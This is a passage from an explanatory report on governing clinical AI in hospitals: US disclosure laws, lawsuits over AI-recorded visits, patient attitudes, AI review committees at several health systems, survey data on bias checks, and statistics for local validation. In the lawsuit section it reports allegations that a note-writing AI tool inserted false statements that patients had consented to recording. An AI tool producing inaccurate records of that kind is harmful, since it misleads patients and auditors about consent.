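| Texas H.B. 149 | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure |

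H.B. 149 requires disclosure that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system". This wording fits the sepsis score badly, because the score processes a patient's laboratory results without the patient interacting with it. A cautious hospital would tell patients anyway, and it may do so through a link to a web page.

H.B. 149 sets penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. But patients cannot sue under this law. Only the state's attorney general can, and providers first get 60 days to fix the problem. S.B. 1188 sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 if someone knowingly used health information for financial gain.

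European disclosure rules also vary in breadth. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, while a 2025 Italian law requires it whenever clinicians use AI in a patient's care.

The California and Texas disclosure laws do not require telling patients how accurate a tool is. A Texas hospital could comply by telling patients that it uses AI to help detect sepsis, even if the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

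### Lawsuits over recorded visits

The best-known lawsuits are about recording, and they avoid most of the difficulties Cohen describes. In California, a clinician generally needs the patient's agreement before recording a visit. A patient who sues over a secret recording does not have to show that AI led to the wrong treatment.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in November 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports that Sharp had begun using Abridge, a note-writing app, that April. Saucedo says a clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent, and that he found out by reading his medical notes, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review). He wants damages and a correction to his records. Sharp said it could not comment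 on pending litigation, ArcaMax reports.

The complaint also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the same allegation in the Sharp case and another California suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, and attributes the false statements to notes generated by the tool. If that is true, a consent entry shows only that the software was running, and an auditor who checked whether every recorded visit had one would find no problem.

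TechTarget reports that in April 2026 three patients filed a similar suit against two more California health systems that used Abridge, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) says they discussed sensitive medical information that they reasonably expected to stay confidential.

These are allegations, and a court may reject them. But the sums involved give hospitals a strong reason to ask patients before recording them. The Sharp suit cites a state law allowing $5,000 per violation, so 10,000 unlawful recordings could cost $50 million. A hospital faces no comparable penalty for using a biased risk score that it has never tested for bias.

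### What patients want and how they respond

In the surveys that Mello and colleagues cite, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care. Only a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. There is little doubt that people generally want to be told, though it is easy to say so in a survey, where they give up nothing to get the information.

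Interviews show more disagreement. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, many patients saw AI as part of the doctor's own reasoning. One said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Some patients were less interested in the details because they trusted their doctor, while others were more interested because they wanted control.

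Attitudes also vary by country, at least toward robots. Cohen cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC of more than 11,000 people in several countries. The share who would let a robot perform minor surgery, if studies had shown that it did better than a doctor, ranged from 36% in the United Kingdom to 73% in Nigeria. People may feel differently about software that only advises a doctor, but basing one country's consent policy on another's surveys would be risky.

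Some evidence suggests that giving patients more detail changes whether they consent. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier* reports that when NYU Langone Health, a New York health system, disclosed how it stored data, the consent rate fell from 81.6% to 55.3%. Censinet is a vendor describing someone else's result, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size. The shorter explanation may have won agreement from people who would have refused had they known more, or the added detail may have alarmed people about ordinary data storage. A hospital that wants a high consent rate has an incentive to keep the form vague.

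More detail also doesn't guarantee understanding. Cohen summarises research on informed consent in general, which has found that most patients do not understand what they are told, even after careful efforts to explain it, and that many who do understand are reluctant to use the information. Standard forms are worse. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes "front-door consent", long paperwork that patients rarely read and must accept to get care at the clinic. Adding a paragraph about AI to such a form does almost nothing for patients, even though the hospital gets their signatures.

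Cohen proposed a better test of whether AI matters to patients' decisions. Researchers would give people the same medical recommendation, mention the AI to only some of them, and compare how many accept. To measure understanding, they could ask participants afterwards what the AI had done and who had made the final decision. A much lower acceptance rate among people told about the AI would support the claim that AI is material, but it would not show that those who refused had chosen well.

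### What a patient can and cannot catch

Consent works best when patients can see what they might object to. People know whether they want a microphone in the room, whether a company may keep the recording, and whether they would rather talk to a nurse than a chatbot. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* treats objections like these, about outside vendors, weak security or too little human oversight, as a firmer basis for refusal than a general right to decide which tools a doctor may use to think. It also counts doubts about whether a model has been validated for patients like the one refusing as a firmer basis. Those doubts are reasonable, but the patient has to rely on the hospital to answer them.

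Bias is much harder for a patient to catch. The cost-based risk score described earlier was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. A Black patient with five chronic conditions who was left out of the care programme would simply have received no invitation. The patient would have needed the scores and medical records of thousands of other people to discover the bias.

Some authors nevertheless want doctors to warn patients about bias. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes disclose the risk of systematic bias, along with the risks of cyberattacks and of a mismatch between the AI's assumptions and the patient's circumstances. *Race in the Machine* argues for reforming informed consent because medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care, and people of colour should know that it is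 managing their health.

Cohen's example is a breast cancer tool whose training data included too few African-American women, who tend to differ from White women in breast density. If the tool is still better than the alternative, a doctor could explain the uncertainty and let the patient decide, much as doctors do when offering a dying patient a drug tested on a different cancer. This is a good use of consent, but it works only if someone has already found the gap in the data. Cohen doubts that an average doctor or hospital could have known about the bias in the cost-based score. Without that knowledge, the doctor can give only a general warning, and the patient cannot tell whether refusing the tool would mean better care or a human judgement with the same bias.

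*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* offers another reply in support of disclosure, arguing that patients who know AI contributed to their scan are better able to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is convincing for errors about an individual patient. Patients know whether they have the allergy that appears in their notes, and Saucedo says he learned of the recording from his own notes. A patient who knows that software drafted the note has a good reason to read it closely.

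The reply is much weaker for error rates. In the invented sepsis example near the start, the score missed 4 of the 40 patients who spoke the hospital's main language and 6 of the 10 who did not. Suppose the hospital tells all of them about the score. Two of the four missed patients in the larger group complain, but only one of the six in the smaller group does, because complaining in a second language is difficult. The hospital now has twice as many complaints from the group for which the score works well. Even these complaints depend on the patients surviving and realising that an alert should have sounded. Someone has to count the patients who never complained, as well as those who did, to find the real difference in error rates.

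## Setting up a hospital AI committee and judging its record

A hospital AI committee can order that count before staff start using a tool and refuse the tool if the results are bad. Several US health systems have published detailed accounts of how their committees work, but much less about which tools the committees stopped and why.

### How a tool moves through a committee

Suppose a hospital wants to switch on a sepsis score from its electronic records vendor. The committee can review the score only if it knows about it, so the process starts with an inventory of the hospital's tools. Duke University's health system requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers both formulas that doctors derived from the medical literature and software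 that learned from data, so staff don't have to decide whether a tool counts as AI.

Bought tools are harder to list than those built in-house. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 80% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their electronic records company. A new score may therefore arrive as a feature of software the hospital already owns. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, has a committee for all AI that affects clinical care. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) are confident that this committee knows about tools built in-house, but they admit that it may miss AI that a vendor includes in a larger product and doesn't market as an algorithm.

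Chat tools raise a different problem because one inventory entry can cover hundreds of uses. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer explains that it set up a secure chat platform, let all its staff experiment and monitored what they used it for. That is better than in the veterans' hospitals, where nobody checked the prompts, but staff can still rely on a wrong answer while their use is being monitored.

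Once a tool is on the list, the person who wants it must explain what it is for. UW Health splits its intake form into two parts. The requester answers the basic questions, and if the committee is interested, it sets up a subcommittee with the right expertise to help complete the rest. UC Davis Health, in California, asks about strategy and support before it looks at safety. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions, which include how the hospital will measure the tool's effect and whether it could separate that effect from those of other changes in care. For the sepsis score, the requester would have to say which nurses will answer the alerts and how they find sepsis now.

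The committee then decides how closely to review each product. At Mayo Clinic, regulatory experts can clear a simple product in 30 minutes, after its developers have spent a few hours describing it and gathering evidence of quality controls. A full review takes about two weeks and at least one board meeting, according to Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*. The choice depends mainly on whether the FDA might regulate the product as a medical device. A sepsis score built at Mayo would probably get the full review, because it estimates the risk of a specific disease and nurses have little time to question it.

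However, a tool's legal status is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A tool that selects patients for extra support can look administrative, but the cost-based score described earlier caused harm when used this way. Loufek and colleagues say that fast-tracked teams must still follow Mayo's safety and bias standards, but the full board does not examine their products in the same depth.

Every approved tool also needs named people responsible for it. Stanford wants three: someone from the clinical service that will use the tool, someone who controls the budget, and someone who looks after the software. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital record the clinical owner along with the intended patients, the prohibited uses and the exact version in use. Without a record of the version, nobody can tell whether the vendor has changed the score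 since the committee approved the tool.

During the review, the UC Davis committee considers whether the tool was trained on data from patients similar to the hospital's own, whether it works fairly for vulnerable groups, and whether it is at least as good as existing methods. Local validation and silent evaluation help answer many of these questions. Stanford also uses a computer simulation that combines a tool's accuracy with the time staff have to respond. For example, Epic's original model correctly flagged about 23 patients with sepsis per 1,000 admissions in the Michigan audit. If nurses had time for only half the alerts and picked them at random, they would reach about 12 of those patients.

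Finally, the committee can approve the tool, refuse it or ask for changes, which is often the most useful option. For example, the hospital could try the sepsis score on two wards first, raise the alert threshold, or require sensitivity figures for each language group after three months.

### Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford compared

The three health systems made different choices about who decides, what they review and how much power the reviewers have.

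| | Duke | Mayo Clinic | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of data science, quality and subcommittee leaders | A board whose voting members are mostly practising doctors | Executives of the health system and medical school |
| Which tools | All algorithms that may affect patient care | Digital health products developed at Mayo | Proposed uses of AI, except some low-risk ones |
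| Power | Approves tools and manages them in use | Makes recommendations | Decides whether a tool goes ahead |

Duke Health says it reviews a tool at checkpoints from development or purchase through testing and demonstration to deployment, and monitors it afterwards. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases, which include measuring the model on past data during development and a silent evaluation. The committee can therefore reconsider a tool when results come in, whereas an ethics board may approve a study once and never see it again. These repeated reviews take a lot of work. Duke had 52 algorithms to oversee in 2022, with one main committee and three subcommittees, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

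Mayo set up its board in 2022 because nobody followed the software it built in-house from development into care. The ethics board already reviewed research, and other departments dealt with privacy, security and vendor products. The new board judges a product's risk under FDA rules, recommends whether to notify the agency and lists the safety controls the developers should apply. Other committees and executives use its reports in their decisions. Loufek and colleagues do not describe the board as having any power to stop a product.

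The make-up of Mayo's board is also a weakness. Doctors from fields such as cardiology and radiology know a lot about how a wrong output could affect treatment, but nurses often answer the alerts. Loufek and colleagues list nursing among the perspectives the board should add. They also say the board has no direct link to patients, because the products are proprietary and the board discusses business risks.

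At Stanford, the Data Science Executive Committee chooses which AI tools advance, and other people assess them. The committee meets monthly to read their reports. The process is called FURM, short for fair, useful and reliable models, and *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three stages. The first covers what the tool is for, how useful it would be, what it would cost and what ethical problems it raises. The second covers installing it and assigning owners, and the third covers measuring its effects.

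Patients have more say at Stanford than at Mayo. For each tool, a separate ethics team called HEAL-AI interviews eight to ten people, including developers, future users and patients. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* says the team also consults a standing panel of patients on questions such as consent and whether missed cases are worse than false alarms. The panel and outside ethics experts then check the draft report. The assessment should take no more than 30 days. The ethics team can recommend rejecting a tool, but only Stanford's executives can reject it.

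A process this thorough is slow. In early 2024, Stanford's data science team had enough staff to complete one stage of an assessment a month, so a tool that needed all three stages took up three months of the team's capacity. For a GPT-4 tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, the team assessed only ethics, skipping the usefulness and cost estimates, so that a pilot could begin. Stanford now has a way of deciding which tools need an assessment. Software that transcribes a Zoom meeting does not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*.

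Duke's approach looks best suited to catching harm, because it starts with compulsory registration and gives reviewers several chances to change their minds. Adding Stanford's patient interviews would make it stronger. But this judgement is based on the systems' designs, since nobody has compared how many harmful tools the three let through.

### What committees have refused or removed

Three health systems have published counts of their decisions.

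| Committee | Went ahead | Did not go ahead | Removed after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health, up to 2022 | 10 deployments | 1, judged not good enough | 2, no longer needed |
| UC Davis, from March 2021 to about 2023 | 14 of 20 models approved | 1, too little support from those affected | 1, doubts about fairness |
| Stanford, up to early 2024 | 2 of 6 proposals | 4, of which 3 mainly because of cost | None reported |

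UW Health's figures cover nine applications. Deployments outnumbered applications at least partly because the health system sometimes replaced a tool with a better version. Neither removal was a response to harm. Liao and colleagues use "retirement" for a tool that worked but is no longer needed. In the one case of the two that they explain, a model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital scheduled more doctors every day and no longer needed the prediction.

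The tool that UW Health never deployed is closer to an example of review preventing harm. Reviewers found that it performed too poorly to use in care. Liao and colleagues do not name the tool or give its results, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm it might have done.

UC Davis provides the best example of a committee acting on a possible harm. It took a model out of service over questions about whether the information the model used was fair or biased. Williams and colleagues do not say which model it was, how long staff had used it or whether it had disadvantaged anyone. The committee also declined to continue evaluating a model because the people it would affect did not agree on it. That leaves at least four of the 20 models without a stated outcome. Some of the 14 approvals depended on a successful pilot, so some of those models may not have reached patients.

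Stanford's decisions depended mostly on cost and the number of patients affected. A tool to spot heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost. Another, meant to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department, required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group of patients. The team projected that cases missed by a third tool, a sepsis model, would cost so much, for example through longer hospital stays, that the model would need outside funding. Callahan and colleagues do not say why the fourth, which estimated calcium in the heart's arteries from existing scans, had not advanced.

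The stated reason for the decision on the sepsis model was financial, but the decision was also partly about safety, because the cost came from patients the model would miss. Stanford's ethics reviewers had also pointed out that nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting. Cost can therefore sometimes work as a crude safety check, but it fails when a harmful tool is cheap to run or when someone else pays for the harm.

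The two tools that Stanford advanced also had ethical problems. One screened for blocked arteries in the legs. Its developers wanted to find more missed cases among patients who were not white men, but the data suggested that most of the patients it screened would be white. The other improved medical documentation and billing codes, and could have raised patients' bills. Callahan and colleagues say the executives favoured projects whose ethical problems staff could monitor or fix by changing how people used the tool. That standard is reasonable if someone later checks whether patients' bills went up.

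Mayo's figures are less reliable. Loufek and colleagues' article gives the number of requests as "(300?)", the number reviewed as "(150?)" and the share receiving a full review as "(15%?)". The question marks suggest that someone meant to confirm these figures before publication. The article does not report how many products the board advised against.

In the table, only UW Health's decision not to deploy a tool and UC Davis's decision to remove one clearly came from concern about how the tool performed or whom it might disadvantage. Committees may well have found other faults, but they seldom publicise the tools they reject.

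### Interviews with people who work with review boards

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. The interviewees worked with AI in health, finance, technology and other fields. Eight of them, including all four in health, had a board at their organisation that reviewed algorithms.

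Three of the four health boards could block a tool. One decided by majority vote, another required a unanimous vote, and at the third the co-chairs decided. If the unanimous vote is needed for approval, a single worried member can veto a tool. On the fourth board, clinicians reviewed tools only when developers asked and had no power over the result. A hospital with a board like that could truthfully say that doctors review its AI, even though developers who expected criticism could avoid review by not asking for it.

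Review could also be slow. One interviewee in health said full approval of a tool connected to electronic records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

No interviewee considered an ethics board sufficient for overseeing AI. Interviewees pointed out that these boards are limited in what they review and are not designed to monitor a tool in long-term use. One of the health boards still required ethics board review as part of its own process. UW Health's AI committee works with the ethics board to try to ensure that every AI application falls under either clinical or research oversight.

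Almost everyone struggled to define success. Boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but nobody could give a threshold for a good result. Two people wanted to count the mistakes that review had caught. Another suggested that a strong reputation and an absence of lawsuits might be signs of success, but a hospital could have both while using a biased score that nobody had examined.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern AI, but their evidence is weak. They interviewed one or a few people from each field, recruited some of them at a conference on fairness and accountability, and did not examine the boards' decisions. The interviews are better evidence of how boards differ and what people find difficult about running them.

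### What the national hospital surveys measured

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their use of information technology, with funding from the federal health department. Chang and colleagues analysed the results for non-federal hospitals and found that 66% used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Predictive AI includes risk scores but not note-writing tools or chatbots.

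The survey asked hospitals that used predictive AI what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of check | Models checked | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All or most | 63% | 71% |
| | Some or few | 17% | 11% |
| | Any | 80% | 82% |
| Bias | All or most | 44% | 57% |
| | Some or few | 29% | 17% |
| | Any | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | All or most | Not asked | 58% |
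| | Some or few | Not asked | 20% |
| | Any | Not asked | 79% |

(The last three figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

These categories explain why headlines about the same survey differ. The 2023 figures support both "44% of hospitals check for bias" and "73% of hospitals check for bias", depending on whether hospitals that checked only a few models count. University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* uses the lower figure, which comes from an analysis of the 2023 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in 2025. They found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues' figure for accuracy was two percentage points higher, probably because the two teams processed the answers differently.

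The share of hospitals that checked any models for bias barely changed between the two years, but the share that checked most or all of them grew. If the hospitals' answers are accurate, this is progress, because a hospital that checks most of its models is less likely to leave a harmful one unchecked than a hospital that checks only a few.

In 2024, about 74% of hospitals said they had checked at least a few of their models for bias, about 5% said they had checked none, and 21% answered "don't know". The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models, the hospital may have no working inventory, or another department may be doing the checks without telling anyone.

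### The gap between richer and poorer hospitals

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to use predictive models and to evaluate them. Nong points out that well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients, while poorer ones buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit the people they treat. The hospitals that most need to evaluate models locally are therefore less likely to do so.

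Chang and colleagues compare independent hospitals with those that belong to a larger system and can share its specialists, but they don't report hospitals' wealth. The table shows the percentage of hospitals in each group that checked all or most of their models.

| | Independent, 2023 | In a system, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 66% | 41% | 76% |
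| Bias | 30% | 46% | 31% | 62% |

The gap in bias checks between hospitals in systems and independent hospitals grew from 16 to 31 percentage points in a year, because hospitals in systems improved while independent ones did not. The figures for independent hospitals are fairly uncertain, since only about 170 of those that responded in 2024 used predictive AI.

Belonging to a health system may also inflate the evaluation rates hospitals report. The survey accepted evaluations that used data from the wider system, so if a 20-hospital system tested a model once, all 20 hospitals could report having evaluated it. The sepsis audits showed that a model can work well at one site and badly at another, and a single test might not show at which hospitals it works badly.

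Small hospitals cannot simply copy Stanford. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that adding one AI model to a hospital's routine costs more than $200,000. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, found that existing guidance tends to be written for large academic health systems with specialists in areas from statistics to record software. They propose five levels of oversight so that a hospital can choose a target that suits its resources. This is more realistic than a single standard, but a bad sepsis score is just as dangerous to patients at a hospital on the lowest level. A hospital that cannot afford to test a high-risk tool could rely on a partner that can, or decline to use it.

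### Who is responsible for checking

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Hospitals could choose more than one answer:

- A committee or task force specifically for predictive models (66%)
- Division or department leaders (60%)
- A committee for clinical decision support in general (56%)
- A designated senior executive (55%)
- IT staff (41%)
- None of these (3%)

The survey did not offer ethics boards as an answer, so its results cannot show how many hospitals involve one in checking AI. The omission suggests that few hospitals were expected to.

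About three-quarters of hospitals chose more than one answer, and 38% chose four or five. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a financial model. Several reviewers can catch more problems than one reviewer can, if each knows what to examine. Otherwise the department head may assume the committee has checked subgroup performance, while the committee assumes the IT staff have done it.

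### Do committees catch harm?

Supporters of hospital committees can cite growing numbers of reviews and evaluations, which measure activity rather than results. A hospital using the cost-based risk score could have checked the score's cost predictions for Black and White patients, truthfully reported that it had checked for accuracy and bias, and still missed the harm. The survey did not ask what the evaluations found or whether anyone changed or stopped a tool as a result.

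The hospitals also report on themselves. Programme staff wrote the accounts of Duke, Mayo, Stanford, UW Health and UC Davis, and hospital employees answer the national survey. They know their own procedures best, but have reasons to present them well. Only 58% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for characteristics such as size and location, but this does not remove the bias if, among otherwise similar hospitals, the ones with weak oversight are less willing to answer.

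Among the hospitals that responded in 2024 and used predictive AI, 57% checked all or most of their models for bias. If the figure were, hypothetically, 37% among those that did not respond, and both groups used AI equally often, the national figure would be about 47%. Changes in which hospitals responded could also account for part of the apparent improvement since 2023.

Committees may also be lenient with tools their leaders want. At Stanford, senior executives sit on the committees, and the health system counts revenue, savings and shorter hospital stays as "hard value". Thirteen of Hadley and colleagues' 17 interviewees described tension between responsible use of AI and profit, and four worried that oversight could be mostly for show. Stanford advanced the documentation and billing tool, which could pay for itself, but not the heart attack tool, which needed outside funding. The billing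 tool would also affect about 35,000 patients a year, so the decision doesn't prove favouritism, but it does show that a tool that brings in money has an advantage unrelated to safety.

But without senior leaders, a committee may have nobody who can pay for monitoring or make a department stop using a tool. Six interviewees said leaders' support was important to success, and Hadley and colleagues paraphrase one as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." The University of Michigan's long delay in replacing Epic's original sepsis model suggests that expertise alone may not be enough. Instead of excluding executives, a hospital could keep the assessors separate from them, as Stanford does, and require executives to give written reasons whenever they overrule a safety concern.

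Defenders of committees can also argue that counting refusals misses most of their work. A developer who knows that the committee will ask about subgroup performance may fix a problem before applying, or never submit the tool. When Stanford's team advises against a tool, it discusses changes that might alter the recommendation, and its ethics team coaches applicants on improving their plans. If a committee makes a tool safer and then approves it, the records show only an ordinary approval.

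This is plausible, and it would explain why committees that refuse few applications might still do a lot of good. However, a committee that approves everything without reading it would also refuse few. To tell the two apart, a hospital could keep the developer's original plan, record each fault that reviewers found, and note what the developer changed. Outside researchers could also test committees with deliberately flawed applications, just as they could test ethics boards. A committee that spots the flaw still has to measure how badly the tool performs on the hospital's own patients.

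## Testing a tool on local patients before use

Before staff rely on a tool, a hospital AI committee can ask for five tests, which get slower and more expensive as they get closer to patient care.

| Test | Harm it can reveal | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the target | A tool that predicts cost, or doctors' suspicion, instead of illness | Errors in predicting a sound target |
| Local validation on past records | Low accuracy, risk estimates that are too high or too low | Faults in live data, staff's reactions |
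| Comparing subgroups | Worse accuracy for a group with enough cases | Gaps in small groups |
| Silent evaluation | Missing or late data, too many alerts | Automation bias, ignored alerts |
| Pilot with staff | Automation bias, alert overload, disrupted work | Rare injuries, later drift |

Vendors test their products, but results from other hospitals can be a poor guide to how a tool will perform locally. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for local evaluation. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth. It had performed well in development, but its area under the curve was only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 other deliveries. Refitting the model to the local data raised the figure to 0.75.

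### Checking what the tool predicts

The developers' documents should name the target, the outcome they trained the tool to predict. The committee has to decide whether that target fairly measures what patients need. The cost-based risk score's target did not, and common fairness statistics can hide this kind of fault.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest that an audit could flag a cost-based target by comparing how often the tool selects each group. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that standard checks of this kind could not have caught that score, and the figures from the original audit support them. Black patients made up about 12% of those studied but 17.7% of those automatically selected, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the tool favoured Black patients.

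A target that requires follow-up can also leave people out of the data. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 690 scores and rules on the medical website MDCalc. In 177 of them (26%), the target outcome depended on following patients after their first visit, and for 70 of these the investigators had to phone or see at least some patients again. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, excluded patients they could not reach. People who have no phone or cannot afford to travel may therefore be missing from the data behind such rules. The study shows only that bias could have entered this way, because it did not measure whether the rules work worse for anyone.

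With a sepsis score, the committee also needs to know whether the tool detects illness or, like Epic's original model, predicts when clinicians will recognise it. To test this, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes that independent assessors estimate the period in which each patient's illness began. The hospital then compares that period with when the tool first alerted and when staff recognised the illness.

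Suppose the assessors conclude that a patient's sepsis began between 8:00 and 10:00, and staff recognised it at 14:00. An alert at 11:00 would have given three hours' warning, while one at 14:30 would have given none, although an ordinary accuracy test might count the later alert as a success. An alert at 7:00 is hard to interpret, because the patient may not have had sepsis yet. If most alerts come after recognition, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends restricting the model to patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

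### Accuracy and calibration on past records

The cheapest way to measure local accuracy is to run the tool on the hospital's old records and compare its output with what happened to the patients. The committee should ask for the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the threshold the hospital plans to use, as well as the area under the curve.

It should also ask about calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones. If a well-calibrated score gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. A score can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. If it reports twice each patient's true risk, the ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but a nurse told to check patients above 10% will also check patients whose true risk is just over 5%.

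Small samples can make calibration look worse or better than it is. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a model for patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The model was perfectly calibrated by design, but among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across samples. A hospital that ran one such study could easily reject a good model.

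A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. If 7% of admissions develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 1,430 admissions to include 100 patients with sepsis and 2,860 to include 200. Riley and colleagues consider these rules only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. For the covid-19 model, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* reports that reasonably precise estimates required 347 patients for the area under the curve and 949 for calibration, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

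Measuring a tool's sensitivity takes more patients when the condition is rarer. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of a tool for finding fractures with an expected sensitivity of 90%. Measuring this to within five percentage points takes about 138 patients with fractures, so the hospital has to test 692 patients if 20% have a fracture and 1,976 if only 7% do.

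Past records omit illnesses that nobody recorded, so if a tool misses a patient's undiagnosed sepsis, the test may count that as a correct "no alert". The records may also list a late laboratory result under the time the nurse drew the blood, which hides the delay.

### How many patients a subgroup comparison needs

A test may find no gap between groups because none exists. According to Roy and colleagues, it may also find none because it examined the wrong features or because the group was too small, and the result looks the same in all three cases. In one of their experiments on artificial data, a method for finding the cause of a gap was right in all 144 cases. When they gave it the wrong list of suspect inputs, it was right in none of 48 cases and produced no warning.

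For sensitivity, the number that matters is how many people in the smaller group have the condition. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of admissions and the sepsis score catches 65% of its cases, compared with 80% in everyone else. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator, uses a formula that can be written like this:

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ k] × [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)]²

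Here n is the number of sepsis cases needed in the smaller group, p₁ is the sensitivity in that group, p₂ is the sensitivity in the rest, and k is how many times more cases the rest has. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With the numbers from the example:

n = [0.65 × 0.35 + (0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 9] × [2.80 ÷ 0.15]² ≈ 86

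If 7% of admissions develop sepsis, 86 cases require about 1,230 admissions from the smaller group. That group is a tenth of the total, so the hospital needs roughly 12,300 admissions in total. Even unlimited data on other patients would only reduce the 86 cases to 80. Other versions of the formula give somewhat different answers. One that pools the two groups to estimate chance variation, like the formula in *Gradient association between pulmonary tuberculosis and diabetes mellitus among households*, gives 72 cases, or about 10,300 admissions in total.

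A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year would see only 35 sepsis cases a year in the smaller group, so it would need about two and a half years of data. A one-year test would have only a 43% chance of detecting the gap. For example, the score might flag 23 of the 35 patients (66%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 81%. The committee could not then rule out that the score works as well for this group as for everyone else. But if the gap is real, the score misses about five more of these patients every year than it would at 80% sensitivity.

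The hospital has several imperfect ways around this. It can use three years of old records, if staff still treat and record sepsis in much the same way. It can also combine its data with those of similar hospitals, although the sepsis audits found large differences between sites. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting "inconclusive" as a verdict alongside pass and fail. That is better than calling the result a pass, and the committee can then keep extra manual checks for the group until it has more data.

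For very small groups, a conclusive result may be impossible. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a disparity must be, for a group of a given size, to be statistically significant. Suppose a score gives no alert to 82% of all patients. In a group of 15, chance alone would leave everyone without an alert about 5.1% of the time, so even this extreme result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

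Comparing many groups raises the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist. A committee that makes 20 comparisons when there are no real gaps should expect about one to look significant by chance. Statistical corrections reduce this risk but increase the number of patients needed, so it is sensible to choose a few groups in advance, based on who is likely to be harmed.

### When fairness measures conflict

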